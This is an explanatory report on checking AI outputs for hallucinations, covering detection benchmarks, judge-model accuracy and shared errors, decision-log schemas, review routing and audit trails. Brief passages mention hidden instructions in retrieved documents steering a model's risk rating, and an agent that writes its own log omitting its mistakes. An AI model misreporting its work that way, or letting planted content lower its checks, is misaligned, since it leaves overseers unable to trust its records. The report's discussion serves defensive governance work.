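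The difference comes largely from how the researchers chose the test material. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that FaithBench uses articles whose summaries the detectors had often disagreed about. A typical set of outputs would include many easier cases, so 57.7% is too pessimistic as a general estimate.

The same paper reports much better results on FaithBench with a judging method called FaithJudge. GPT-4o's score rose from 56.3% in the original test to 79.5%, and a newer model, o3-mini-high, reached 84.0%. A majority vote of four models, including those two, scored 80.2%, so adding weaker judges to o3-mini-high didn't improve the score.

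FaithBench also has a label for claims like claim 3. Annotators called a hallucination "benign" if the article didn't contain the information but world knowledge supported it. An organisation could give such claims their own label, as long as someone has confirmed they are true.

### Natural errors are harder to detect

Many benchmarks contain errors that researchers inserted or asked a model to write. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested the same detectors on such errors and on natural ones. They also built TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers to questions about reference texts of up to 94,000 characters. People labelled each sentence, and an answer counted as faulty if any of its sentences contradicted the text or had no basis in it.

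The table compares a judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a small model that the researchers trained separately for each benchmark. Each result gives precision first, then recall.

| Benchmark | Errors | Faulty answers | Judge model | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on request | 50% | 78%, 87% | 99.9%, 99.3% |
| RAGTruth (questions) | Natural | 18% | 48%, 86% | 64%, 70% |
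| Dolly | Natural | 45% | 65%, 66% | Not tested |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 35% | 60%, 82% | 58%, 77% |

The trained detector was almost perfect on HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 was prompted to write wrong answers. These answers form a visibly separate group when software maps them by wording and meaning, so the detector could probably learn to recognise their style. Natural errors look much like correct answers, and the detector missed 30% of the faulty answers in RAGTruth and 23% in TRIVIA+.

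The judge model's recall on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ looks respectable, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 20% of the sound answers in RAGTruth's test set and 29% of those in TRIVIA+. (The 18% in the table is the share of faulty answers that fits the published RAGTruth results.) If 5% of a firm's agent's answers contained errors and the judge performed as it did on TRIVIA+, about one flag in eight would be correct.

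Repeated sampling did worse on RAGTruth. One version of SelfCheckGPT flagged about 94% of the faulty answers, but it also flagged most of the sound ones, and only 21% of its flags were correct.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the models that wrote the answers date from 2024 or earlier. A current judge might do better, but current agents may also make mistakes that are harder to catch.

### Tests with newer models

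Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one part of the test, half the texts were accurate passages about real people and things, and half contained planted errors. The models had no sources and had to judge from memory, so this part measured whether they could detect false statements rather than conflicts with a source.

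A model could also answer "uncertain", which earned half a point. The published scores can be converted into three rates. These are for the English texts, rounded:

| Model | Correct | Uncertain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 17% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38% | 56% | 7% |

Gemini 3 Flash gave more correct verdicts than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it was wrong more than twice as often because it almost never marked a text as uncertain. A firm that sent uncertain cases to a person would do better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 Mini was wrong as rarely as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but reviewers would receive more than half of all texts.

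Locating the faulty words was harder than detecting that a text contained an error. For English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro located errors with an F1 of 73%, and GPT-5.4 with an F1 of 43%. A reviewer who looked only at the highlighted words would often look in the wrong place.

The models did worse on records of agents at work, which contained planted errors such as a plan with an invented premise, a made-up setting for a tool, or a misreading of what a tool returned. The best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, and several models scored about 50% in Chinese, about the same as guessing.

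Qiu and colleagues report that models that do well on their benchmark also tend to do well at detecting natural hallucinations, so the benchmark is useful for choosing between models. But a model won't necessarily catch the same share of natural errors as it does of benchmark errors, and the results on HaluEval suggest that it might catch a smaller share.

Results were worse on real conversations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested how well six models could find hallucinations in exchanges between people and chatbots. The best F1 was 64%, and only two models caught more than half of the hallucinations (65% and 72%). The six included fairly small open models, such as Mistral-7B, so these figures probably understate what a leading commercial model could do.

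### Checking reports by research agents

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark from 20 reports by research agents. Specialists labelled each sampled sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradicted, based on the scientific literature and not only the report's own citations, so the labels are closer to the truth than those in most benchmarks. Excluding errors the researchers had planted, 27% of the test claims lacked support. The researchers chose important and risky claims to check, so this isn't the error rate for whole reports.

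The paper gives precision and recall for supported claims. The table converts these into approximate figures for flags on inconclusive or contradicted claims. The conversion assumes that 61% of the test claims were supported, an assumption that closely fits most of the published results. All systems used GPT-4.1 unless otherwise noted in the table.

| System | Precision of flags | Recall of flags | Cost per claim |
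|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 46% | 80% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 47% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 93% | 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 80% | 77% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 86% | 80% | Not published |

SAFE searches the web for each fact and reads short extracts. It often treats a claim as unsupported when the search fails, so it catches most problem claims, but more than half of its flags are wrong. GPT-Researcher accepts loosely related passages as support and misses nearly four in five problem claims.

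DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about details that a summary would leave out. It costs $1.16 per claim, or about $230 for a report with 200 claims. Checking ten related claims together reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy falls from 83% to 76%.

The benchmark probably favours DeepFact-Eval because specialists revised their original labels after reading verdicts and reasons from several agents, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval. If a specialist wrongly accepted one of its arguments, the researchers then scored DeepFact-Eval against an incorrect label. They recognise the general risk and plan new expert audits as the benchmark changes.

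Zhan and colleagues used an automatic checker to test six research agents, five commercial and one open, and classed between 22% and 32% of the agents' claims as fabricated or misattributed. They chose questions likely to cause hallucinations, so ordinary questions should produce fewer. The checker was 95% accurate on one fact-checking benchmark and 87% on another, but neither figure measures the share of the agents' errors it caught.

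Misattributed claims, which the cited document doesn't support but another retrieved document does, made up 7% to 21% of the total. A checker that reads only the cited document would flag such a claim, even though it may well be true, while one that searches all retrieved passages would let it through.

### Why a checker may do worse on a firm's own outputs

Errors in the human labels are part of the problem. Chen and colleagues trained their annotators twice, but individual annotators were still only about 77% accurate. Accuracy rose to 89% when two annotators agreed, so the team collected up to six labels for each sentence. A firm that relies on one person's labels may measure that person's mistakes along with the checker's.

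A checker that disagrees with a benchmark's official label isn't always wrong. DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy rose from 85% to 95% after Huang and colleagues examined the cases where it disagreed with the labels in SciFact, an older benchmark. Many of those cases involved ambiguous claims or labels that didn't match the evidence.

Detectors also do worse on long documents. On TRIVIA+, the judge model's F1 was 71% for texts under 1,000 characters and 62% for texts over 5,000. The trained detector's F1 fell from 73% to 50%. Some of this could reflect a different share of faulty answers, which also affects F1, but every detector's score fell. ReDeEP couldn't process between 14% and 22% of the answers because the texts were too long. A firm should know whether its checker reports such a failure or just raises no flag.

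Training a detector on one kind of material may not help with another. Qiu and colleagues trained two small models on planted errors, and both improved on new examples from the same benchmark. On other benchmarks, the models improved on Chinese texts but got worse on English texts and on agents' records. A detector trained on news and encyclopedia articles might likewise work less well on a brokerage's policies.

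The choice of checker also affects how many errors a firm appears to have. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that the measured share of unsupported citations depends on both the agent and the checker, so a firm can't treat it as a property of the agent alone. The paper proposes using human labels to set a threshold with a guaranteed catch rate. The standard way to do this is:

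1. Have people find a set of unsupported citations, for example 99 of them.
2. Let the checker score each one for support, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. To catch at least 90%, take the 90th score as the threshold. With *n* citations and a permitted miss rate of *α*, this is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

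The guarantee is an average over many samples, and it holds only if the new citations resemble the labelled ones. A change of subject, model or document collection can break it. It also doesn't limit false alarms. If the checker separates good and bad citations poorly, the threshold will be so high that reviewers receive most of the output. The guarantee covers only unsupported citations, so claim 2 could still pass.

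### Measuring recall with a small sample

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often label more of the rare or interesting cases, then have to correct for this when they calculate recall. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrong numbers in papers by AI research agents, drew about 40% of its sample from numbers that a strict checker had certified as traceable to their source and the rest from numbers it had not certified. The study then weighted the results to correct for this sampling.

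A made-up example shows why the weights matter. A checker flags 100 of 1,000 claims, and experts label 50 flagged and 50 unflagged claims. They find 30 errors in the flagged group and 2 in the unflagged group. Recall within the sample is 30/32, or 94%. But each flagged claim in the sample represents 2 claims and each unflagged one represents 18, so the checker caught an estimated 60 errors and missed 36 across all 1,000 claims. The estimated recall is then 60/96, or 63%.

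The 63% estimate is very uncertain because the sample contained only 2 missed errors. If experts had found 1, the estimate would have been 77%, and if they had found 4, it would have been 45%. *Beyond fabrication* therefore calculates a margin of error. It resamples whole papers to do this because mistakes in the same paper tend to be related.

Sample size also matters when a firm tests its judge model. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) calibrated its citation checker by reviewing 50 to 100 of the checker's judgements. If people agreed with 45 of 50 judgements, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

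### When the judge shares the writer's mistakes

A judge model may make the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to grade others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The effect was strongest for models from the same company as the judge. A judge that compares the answer with a source should rely less on what it learned in training, but it may still misread the source in the same way as the model that wrote the answer.

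This is different from self-preference, which *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines as the extra probability that a judge will favour its own inferior answer over an equally poor one from another model. The paper compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer to the same question from a similarly capable model. If the rates are equal, the question is probably just hard. Using a judge from another company would remove self-preference, but that judge could still fail on the same hard questions.

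In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared the errors of ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between any two, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies.

The effect on a pair of judges is easy to calculate. If each is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

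P(both wrong) = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two judges each have a 10% error rate and their errors are uncorrelated, both misjudge the same 1% of claims. With a correlation of 0.21, that share rises to 2.9%. A firm that skips review whenever the two judges agree would miss nearly three times as many errors as it expected if it had assumed their errors were independent.

Errors that judges share also make comparisons between systems look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another until the researchers accounted for the shared errors. A firm that uses several judges to choose between two agents could easily pick one because of a difference that isn't real.

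Changing the type of judge may not remove the overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes, and the more expensive versions had the same problem. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or unclear criteria. If unclear criteria were the cause, a firm could reduce the overlap by writing clearer ones.

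Human labels can reveal errors that judges share. One version of Chen and colleagues' judge had an F1 of 93% against labels made by a language model, but 69% against human labels. Fadeeva and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-4o with web search to label claims. It was right on about 90% of the claims it called true, but about 40% of those it called false or unverifiable. After people reviewed the second group, overall accuracy on one model's answers rose from 78% to 91%.

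Automatic labels can be much better than that. In *Peerify* (2026), which covers claims from reviews of scientific papers, they matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims and did about equally well on objective and subjective ones. But checking this required people to label the 300 claims. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share.

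### Evidence from law, medicine and news

Most evidence from professional work is about how often AI tools make mistakes, or about individual cases. It rarely shows what share of the mistakes a flag would have caught.

In law, the best measurement covered here is the test of GANDR described earlier, in which recall was 87.5%. Recall would probably be lower in everyday use. The annotators judged whether the cited passages supported the claims, so the figure doesn't count errors in the passages themselves.

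In the cardiology test by Masimov and colleagues, a doctor confirmed the errors, but nobody knows how many errors got past every check. Other studies look only at the quality of the AI's work. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The students generally maintained the quality of their notes, but the drafts often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had symptoms. A checker that only compared each statement in a draft with a recording of the visit would not catch these omissions.

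According to Axios, the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotes in a book about AI and truth, and a reporter who covered AI lost his job for publishing quotes that an AI had made up. Quotes are among the easier things to check, since software can search an interview transcript for the exact words. Both failures became known because somebody noticed the errors, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed.

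### From the flag to the correction

A firm that requires expert review wants to know how many false statements remain after the review. To measure this, researchers would need to take real outputs and have independent experts look for errors in all of them, including those without a flag. They would then record which errors the checker flagged, which flagged outputs reached a reviewer, and whether the reviewer corrected the text. The share of errors that the whole process removes is

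share flagged × share of those reviewed × share of those corrected

where each share counts only the errors that passed the step before. If a checker flags 60% of the errors, 90% of those reach a reviewer in time, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those, the process removes about 43%. All three numbers are invented. Researchers can't safely take them from separate studies, because the errors that a checker flags may be easier or harder for an expert to recognise than the rest.

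None of the studies described here measures how often flags catch factual errors, and there may be no published study that does. Huang and colleagues come closest. Their specialists first judged claims unaided, then reviewed the verdicts of increasingly capable agents, and their accuracy on test claims with known answers rose from 61% to 91%. But the specialists were labelling claims for a benchmark, not correcting reports that anyone was about to use. The researchers also chose the claims, so the test doesn't show how many errors would have reached the specialists in practice.

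Automatic repair, which Mulakkayala and colleagues studied, has the same difficulty. Their selection step missed 203 answers that human annotators had marked as containing hallucinations, so the repair step never received them. They therefore don't claim an effect for the whole test set.

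## What is recorded with a flag

The escalation rule requires a source list and an output category as evidence for each output flagged for hallucination risk. According to a note in the *Template*, this evidence must refer to specific logs, such as the framework's decision log. For audits, the firm also needs the log record's ID, references to the related audit events, and a ticket with timestamps that show whether the reviewer met the eight-hour limit.

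### The decision log

FSI-AgentGov defines the decision log in a second *Template*, a schema for recording each important recommendation or action by an agent. It has 32 fields, 22 of them mandatory. Many identify the agent, the user or the request. These six matter most for a flag:

| Field | Content | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| knowledge_sources | The source list | Yes |
| output_category | The kind of output, such as "customer comms", "research", "ops", "policy" or "code" | Yes |
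| confidence_band | High, medium or low | Yes |
| uncertainty_reason_codes | Reasons for doubt, such as missing data or conflicting sources | No |
| human_review_required | True or false | Yes |
| human_review_outcome | Approved, rejected, modified or not required | No |

Each entry in the source list has five fields of its own:

- **source_type:** where the source is, such as a SharePoint site, a file, the web or an internal knowledge base
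- **source_id:** a stable identifier, such as a web address
- **label:** the document's sensitivity label, if known
- **access_mode:** read, write or execute
- **retrieval_method:** search, explicit, RAG or direct link

Because reason codes are optional in the schema, an output can be marked for review without a recorded reason. The schema's sample record, for an agent that summarised policy differences on retention settings with medium confidence, is marked for review but has no reason code. The *Spec*, however, requires "routing reason codes" for every output that the system doesn't simply allow. The schema has no field with that name, and neither document lists any codes, so a firm has to write its own.

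The review outcome field has a similar gap, with no value for escalation, although the *Spec* lets a reviewer escalate an output to compliance or security as well as approve, modify or reject it. It's also unclear how the outcome gets into the log, since the schema recommends storage that nobody can alter and the agent's record may be written hours before the review. The simplest solution is probably a separate review record with the same decision ID.

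### A record for the retention answer

A shortened record for the retention answer could look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| timestamp_utc | 5 October 2026, 09:14 |
| decision_type | Inform |
| summary_of_request | How long to keep customer e-mails |
| knowledge_sources | P1: SharePoint, address of P1, "Internal", read, RAG |
| | P2: SharePoint, address of P2, "Internal", read, RAG |
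| output_category | Policy |
| confidence_band | Medium |
| uncertainty_reason_codes | Conflicting sources; unsupported claim |
| human_review_required | True |
| human_review_outcome | Empty until the review |

This record satisfies the escalation rule, but an auditor could not use it to work out what was wrong with the answer, partly because it doesn't contain the answer. Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, logs each conversation with a Copilot Studio agent, but the audit event includes the transcript's ID rather than its text. Another Microsoft tool can retrieve the text in some cases, if the firm has set it up to capture content.

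The record also identifies the policies by address and doesn't include their text. If someone saves a corrected version of P2 at the same address, an auditor who follows the link will read a text the agent never had.

The two reason codes apply to the answer as a whole. They don't show that the conflict is about claim 1 and the lack of support is about claim 3, so the reviewer has to repeat the checker's work to find out.

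Finally, the schema includes the sources that the agent "used", which could mean the ones it retrieved, cited or relied on. An agent might retrieve ten documents, cite two and base its answer on one. Software can easily log which documents the agent retrieved and cited, but not which ones the model relied on, because a model can cite a document without having drawn on it. The best substitute is a record of which passages support each claim.

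### Fields that would let a reviewer reconstruct the flag

A more useful record would have an entry for each claim. Here are the entries for three claims in the retention answer, using the invented scores from earlier and invented section and version numbers.

| Added field | Claim 1: seven years | Claim 2: starts when the account closes | Claim 3: early deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage | P2, section 3 | P1, section 4 | None |
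| Contradicting passage | P1, section 3 | None | None |
| Document version | P2 v1.0; P1 v2.1 | P1 v2.1 | P2 v1.0; P1 v2.1 |
| Retrieval time | 09:13:52 | 09:13:52 | 09:13:52 |
| Support score | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Verdict label | Supported, sources conflict | Supported | Unsupported |
| Checker version | v2.3, threshold 0.5 | v2.3, threshold 0.5 | v2.3, threshold 0.5 |

A reviewer could now go straight to the conflicting passages. Although claim 2 has no flag, its entry would also show that its only support is P1, the outdated policy.

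The checker version matters because another judge model or threshold could give a different verdict on the same claim. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recommends storing each automated finding with the records it covers, the version of the policy applied, and the model or prompt configuration that produced it. Otherwise, a firm that compares this year's flags with last year's can't tell whether a difference comes from a change in the agent or in the checker.

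*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests logging each retrieved document's search rank, origin and freshness, and a hash of the retrieved text. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. The logging is meant to detect attackers who hide instructions in documents, but ranks would also help explain claim 2. If the missing amendment ranked just below the cut-off, the agent should retrieve more documents. If the search didn't find it, perhaps nobody had added it to the collection.

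### Output category, verdict label and error type

The output category, the verdict label and the error type describe different things, and a firm learns them at different times. They are easy to confuse because some of their values sound alike.

| | Output category | Verdict label | Error type |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The whole output | One claim | A confirmed error |
| When a firm can set it | When the agent answers | After the check | After someone finds the error |
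| Claim 2 | Policy | Supported | Outdated information |
| Claim 3 | Policy | Unsupported | None, because it is true |

FSI-AgentGov has eight error types for the hallucination reports described earlier. The *Portal Walkthrough* defines these six as follows:

| Error type | Definition | Default severity |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | An incorrect statement of a verifiable fact | High |
| Fabrication | Information that doesn't exist in any source | Critical |
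| Outdated information | Information that was once correct | Medium |
| Misattribution | A citation of the wrong document | Medium |
| Calculation error | A mistake in arithmetic or a formula | High |
| Conflation | A mixture of details from two separate things | Medium |

The other two are overconfidence and misleading framing.

The types overlap. Claim 2 is a factual error, but it is also outdated information, since the period did once start when the account closed. It could also count as conflation, because the answer combines the length from P2 with the starting point from P1. The choice of type can affect how quickly staff must act, because *Control 3.10* gives them 24 hours to deal with a high-severity error and 72 hours for a medium one.

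The definition of fabrication is risky too. If "any source" means any source the agent retrieved, claim 3 counts as a critical fabrication even though it's true. Before recording a fabrication, a firm should require someone to establish that the claim is false or that the cited work doesn't exist.

The framework's own tracking software uses a different list of categories. The *Dataverse Schema Reference*, which documents the software's database, lists "CitationMissing" among them, meaning a claim that has no source but may still be accurate. The *Portal Walkthrough* warns that changing the categories later invalidates trend data, so a firm that plans to use the software should choose one list first.

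None of the eight types shows at which stage of the agent's work the error began. Zhan and colleagues separate planning errors from summarising errors, and explicit errors from implicit ones. Recording the stage would help with repairs, since a bad search plan and a misread document need different fixes.

Whichever list a firm uses, each error report should include the ID of the original decision record. The firm can then look up whether the output had a flag, and count the confirmed errors that the checker missed. For claim 2, the two records would show that the checker had marked a false claim as "supported".

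### What the output category is for

The escalation rule sends flagged outputs to an "SME reviewer" without specifying which subject the reviewer should know. The output category narrows the choice, since code might go to an engineer and a customer communication to someone who knows the disclosure rules. The category can also determine how strict the check is. A firm might flag every unsupported claim in a letter to customers but accept a few in research notes for internal use.

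The framework doesn't specify either use. The routing table in the *Spec* is based on agent type, decision type and confidence band. Customer-facing use is only one of the signals that can affect confidence, and the reviewer's checklist has a question about it.

The categories are also too broad for the firm to choose a reviewer from them alone. "Policy" covers both e-mail retention and travel expenses, so the firm would need another field for the subject. The schema doesn't provide for outputs that fit two categories, such as a research summary that an adviser forwards to a customer. For these, the stricter category is the safer choice.

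If the agent chooses the category of its own output, a mistake could lead to a weaker check. In guidance on human approval, AWS warns against letting a language model decide how risky a request is when the model has read the same untrusted content, since that content could lead it to choose a low risk level. AWS recommends fixed rules, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. Fixed rules would also work for output categories. For example, a rule could classify everything sent to an outside address as a customer communication, whatever category the agent chooses.

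### Recording ratings instead of text

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a much smaller record, with eight fields for each exchange between an expert and an AI system. The first three are the task, the AI's conclusion and its reasons, with the conclusion and reasons stored as categories instead of text. The next three are a judge model's ratings, each high, medium or low, of the harm a wrong conclusion could cause, how well the conclusion follows policy, and how well the evidence supports the reasons. The last two record whether the expert overrode the AI and what replaced its conclusion. A medium or low rating for policy or evidence raises a flag.

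The paper includes a small test with 19 fictional rheumatology cases. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists had each written a treatment plan for every case, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated all 57 plans twice against the relevant medical guidelines. Its two policy ratings matched for 84% of plans, and its two evidence ratings matched for 81%. The policy rating differed from the evidence rating for 51% of plans, which is a reason to record them separately.

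But the judge gave only 42% of the specialists' own plans a high rating for evidence, so the system would have flagged at least 11 of the 19. Tempest-Walters attributes the low ratings to the specialists' brief explanations and to treatments whose supporting evidence is outside the guidelines, the same problem as with claim 3.

The harm rating also did little to separate the cases. The judge gave 52 of the 57 plans a high rating, so the field does little to help a firm decide what to review first. The judge's two sets of ratings matched 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.16.

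Categories save space and are easy to count, but they can leave out details a reviewer needs. In the retention answer, "based on written policy" would describe the false claim 2 as well as the true claims 1 and 4. To test how much information the categories lose, Tempest-Walters plans to train one model on the short records and another on the full conversations, but doesn't do so in the paper. The short records would pass if the first model's AUC for predicting poor ratings were less than 0.05 below the second's.

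The proposal's method of recording which old category each new one came from would also help with error types. A firm could then split "outdated information" into two types and still combine them when it compares results with earlier years.

### Recording why the reviewer disagreed

An outcome of "modified" doesn't show what the reviewer objected to. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes recording the individual arguments for and against each possible answer. Agents submit each argument with a cited source. A reviewer can accept, reject or change an argument, or add a new one, and the record includes the reason.

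Each argument has a starting score, *τ*, between 0 and 1. The software then updates the strength of all the arguments together, using the rule

new strength = *σ*(*τ* + 0.3 × (*S* − *A*)), where *σ*(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*))

*S* is the total strength of the arguments that support this one, and *A* is the total strength of those that attack it. After ten rounds, the software adds up the arguments for each answer, subtracts those against it, and selects the answer with the highest total.

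In one invented example, an air-conditioning unit has a fault caused by either a drifting sensor or a loose damper linkage. At first, the sensor explanation has the higher total, 0.907 to 0.839. The reviewer rejects an argument from a service bulletin because the bulletin covers units with other serial numbers. The reviewer also adds a technician's note that a new sensor didn't fix the fault. The sensor explanation's total drops to −1.016, and the linkage explanation now has the higher total, still 0.839.

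An auditor can repeat this calculation from the stored arguments without rerunning a model. But the result depends on the starting scores, which Akhtar and Freeman made up for the example. In their working prototype, the agent that writes an argument also scores it. A document also counts twice if two arguments come from it, the same problem as with copied news reports.

The reasons may be more valuable than the totals. For the retention answer, the reviewer could reject P1 as evidence for claim 2 and cite the amendment. The next person to investigate a retention question would then learn which document had been missing. Much of the system is still a proposal, and Akhtar and Freeman haven't measured how it affects reviewers' workload or the quality of their decisions.

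### What hashes and signatures can prove

Security features can make a record look more reliable than it is. Brömme separates what each one supports from what it leaves open:

| Feature | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The stored text hasn't changed | Whether the text is true |
| External timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | Exactly when the event happened |
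| Signature | A particular key signed the record | Whether the signer was honest or authorised |
| Recorded approval | The log contains an approval linked to a policy | Whether the approver understood the consequences |
| Automated audit finding | A program assessed certain records against a policy | Whether the firm complied with the law |

A firm could preserve the retention answer with all these features, and claim 2 would still be false.

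A log can also be incomplete. Brömme suggests measuring coverage as

*C* = *M* / *N*

where *N* is the number of records that should exist and *M* is the number of those that do. If the checker raised 50 flags last month and the log has review records for 47 of them, coverage is 94%. *N* has to come from somewhere other than the log, such as the checker's own count. If the firm counted only the flags in the log, any that never reached it would vanish from both numbers, and coverage could appear to be 100%.

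*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a format in which each record contains a hash of the previous one, so altering a record later breaks the chain. Each record has 11 mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the type of action and its outcome. None of them is a source list or a verdict label, so the format would need additions to satisfy the escalation rule. One optional field stores a human override, with the reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken.

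Sharif's document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and it was due to expire on 29 September 2026. Another IETF draft, by Sato on human oversight of agents, puts enforcement outside both the agent and the application so that neither can switch it off. The same principle makes sense for flags, since an agent that writes its own log could leave out its mistakes.

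### Flags in an agent's memory

Suppose the agent saves the retention answer in a memory that other agents can read. Later, an employee asks a second agent whose approval is needed to delete a customer's e-mails early. If the flag on claim 3 exists only in the decision log, the second agent will use the claim without warning, and a grounding check against the stored text won't catch the problem.

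The flag has to be part of the memory entry. AWS recommends storing the grounding result and a confidence score with each entry. When a check detects a hallucination, AWS advises flagging everything the agent wrote to memory in that session, checking it again before other agents use it, and alerting any agents that have already read it so they can discard it. AWS's memory service marks outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them, which makes it possible to trace how an error spread. AWS doesn't publish figures on how well these measures work.

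They also depend on the check detecting the error. Claim 2 would enter memory without a flag and stay there until someone found the amendment. To correct the damage, the firm would need to find every later answer that used the entry. In Akhtar and Freeman's similar proposal for past decisions, agents may reuse a decision as a precedent only after it has been verified, and if a reviewer later withdraws it, the system flags the decisions that relied on it.

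The FSI-AgentGov schema would make this tracing difficult because its source types don't include agent memory. An agent might label a memory entry as an internal knowledge base, which would make another agent's guess look like an official document. Adding a source type for agent memory, with the ID of the original decision record, would solve the problem.

The entry should also change after review. If an expert confirms claim 3, the flag should become a note naming the expert and the document they used to confirm it. Otherwise, the same claim could return to the review queue every time an agent uses it.

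### Record-keeping rules

FSI-AgentGov links its hallucination reports to two US record-keeping rules, FINRA Rule 4511 and SEC Rule 17a-4. Its *Troubleshooting* page on supervision recommends keeping supervision records for at least six years under Rule 4511. The tag on the sample decision record ends in "7Y", presumably for seven years. These periods reflect how the framework applies the rules, so a firm should confirm which of its records they cover. An answer sent to a customer may itself be a record, even if it has no flag.

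Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, and Article 26 sets duties for the organisations that use them. Brömme points out that these provisions don't apply to every agent. An internal assistant that answers questions about e-mail retention is probably not a high-risk system.

Sharif's draft gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the logging requirement. However, the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Compliance plans that still use the August 2026 date need updating.

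### The privacy cost of storing full text

Storing every prompt, answer and passage would make flags easy to reconstruct, but it would also create a second copy of any personal data in that text, and someone would have to control access to the copy and delete it on time. The FSI-AgentGov schema instead stores a short summary of the request, a pseudonym for the user and links to the sources. It advises against logging sensitive content unless a policy explicitly allows it.

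Sharif's draft goes further and stores hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs instead of the text. If someone has to delete a record, for instance because a person exercises the right to erasure under EU data protection law, a placeholder replaces it and preserves the chain. A hash can confirm that a text is the original, but a reviewer can't read it or use it to restore a text that the firm has lost.

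Hashes don't always hide personal data. If the log contains a plain hash of each employee's ID, anyone with a staff list can hash every ID and look for matches. Including a secret key in the hash calculation prevents this, as long as the firm keeps the key away from people who read the log.

The best choice of what to store depends on the source. Policies such as P1 and P2 contain little or no personal data, so the firm can safely store the passages that the checker used. For customer files, it could store the location, version and hash of each passage and leave the text in the original system, which already has rules for access and deletion. But once the original is deleted, nobody can check whether the flag was right.

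## How flagged outputs are sent to an expert

After a checker flags an output, the firm has to decide who reviews it, how soon, and whether anyone can use it in the meantime. FSI-AgentGov covers these decisions in three documents. *Escalation Decision Matrix (EDM)*, a template, contains the escalation rule, which sets the reviewer and the time limit. *Confidence / Uncertainty Capture and Routing*, a spec, has a table for routing outputs by confidence. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Trigger Definitions* (2026) lists further cases that need a person. The three documents don't fully agree, so a firm has to settle the differences before adopting them.

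### The routing matrix

The matrix in the *Spec* uses the kind of agent, the agent's confidence, and whether the agent informs, recommends or acts ("executes").

| Agent | Decision type | High confidence | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal (Zone 1) | Inform | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| | Recommend or execute | Block or review | Block or review | Block or review |
| Team (Zone 2) | Inform or recommend | Allow | Review optional | Mandatory review |
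| | Execute | Mandatory review | Mandatory review | Mandatory review |
| Enterprise (Zone 3) | Inform or recommend | Allow | Review required | Escalate |
| | Execute | Allow, within the agent's permissions | Block and escalate | Block and escalate |

Suppose the retention answer has medium confidence because its sources conflict. It only informs the employee, so if it comes from a personal agent, the employee receives it without review. Review is optional for a team agent and required for an enterprise agent.

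The answer might not get a medium rating, though, because a conflict is only one of the signals that determine confidence. If a firm gave more weight to the answer's use of two official policies, it could rate the answer high, and even an enterprise agent could then release it without review.

The *Template* requires that experts see every conflict. The simplest way to ensure this is to add conflicts to the *Spec*'s list of events that override the confidence rating.

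### Who receives the case

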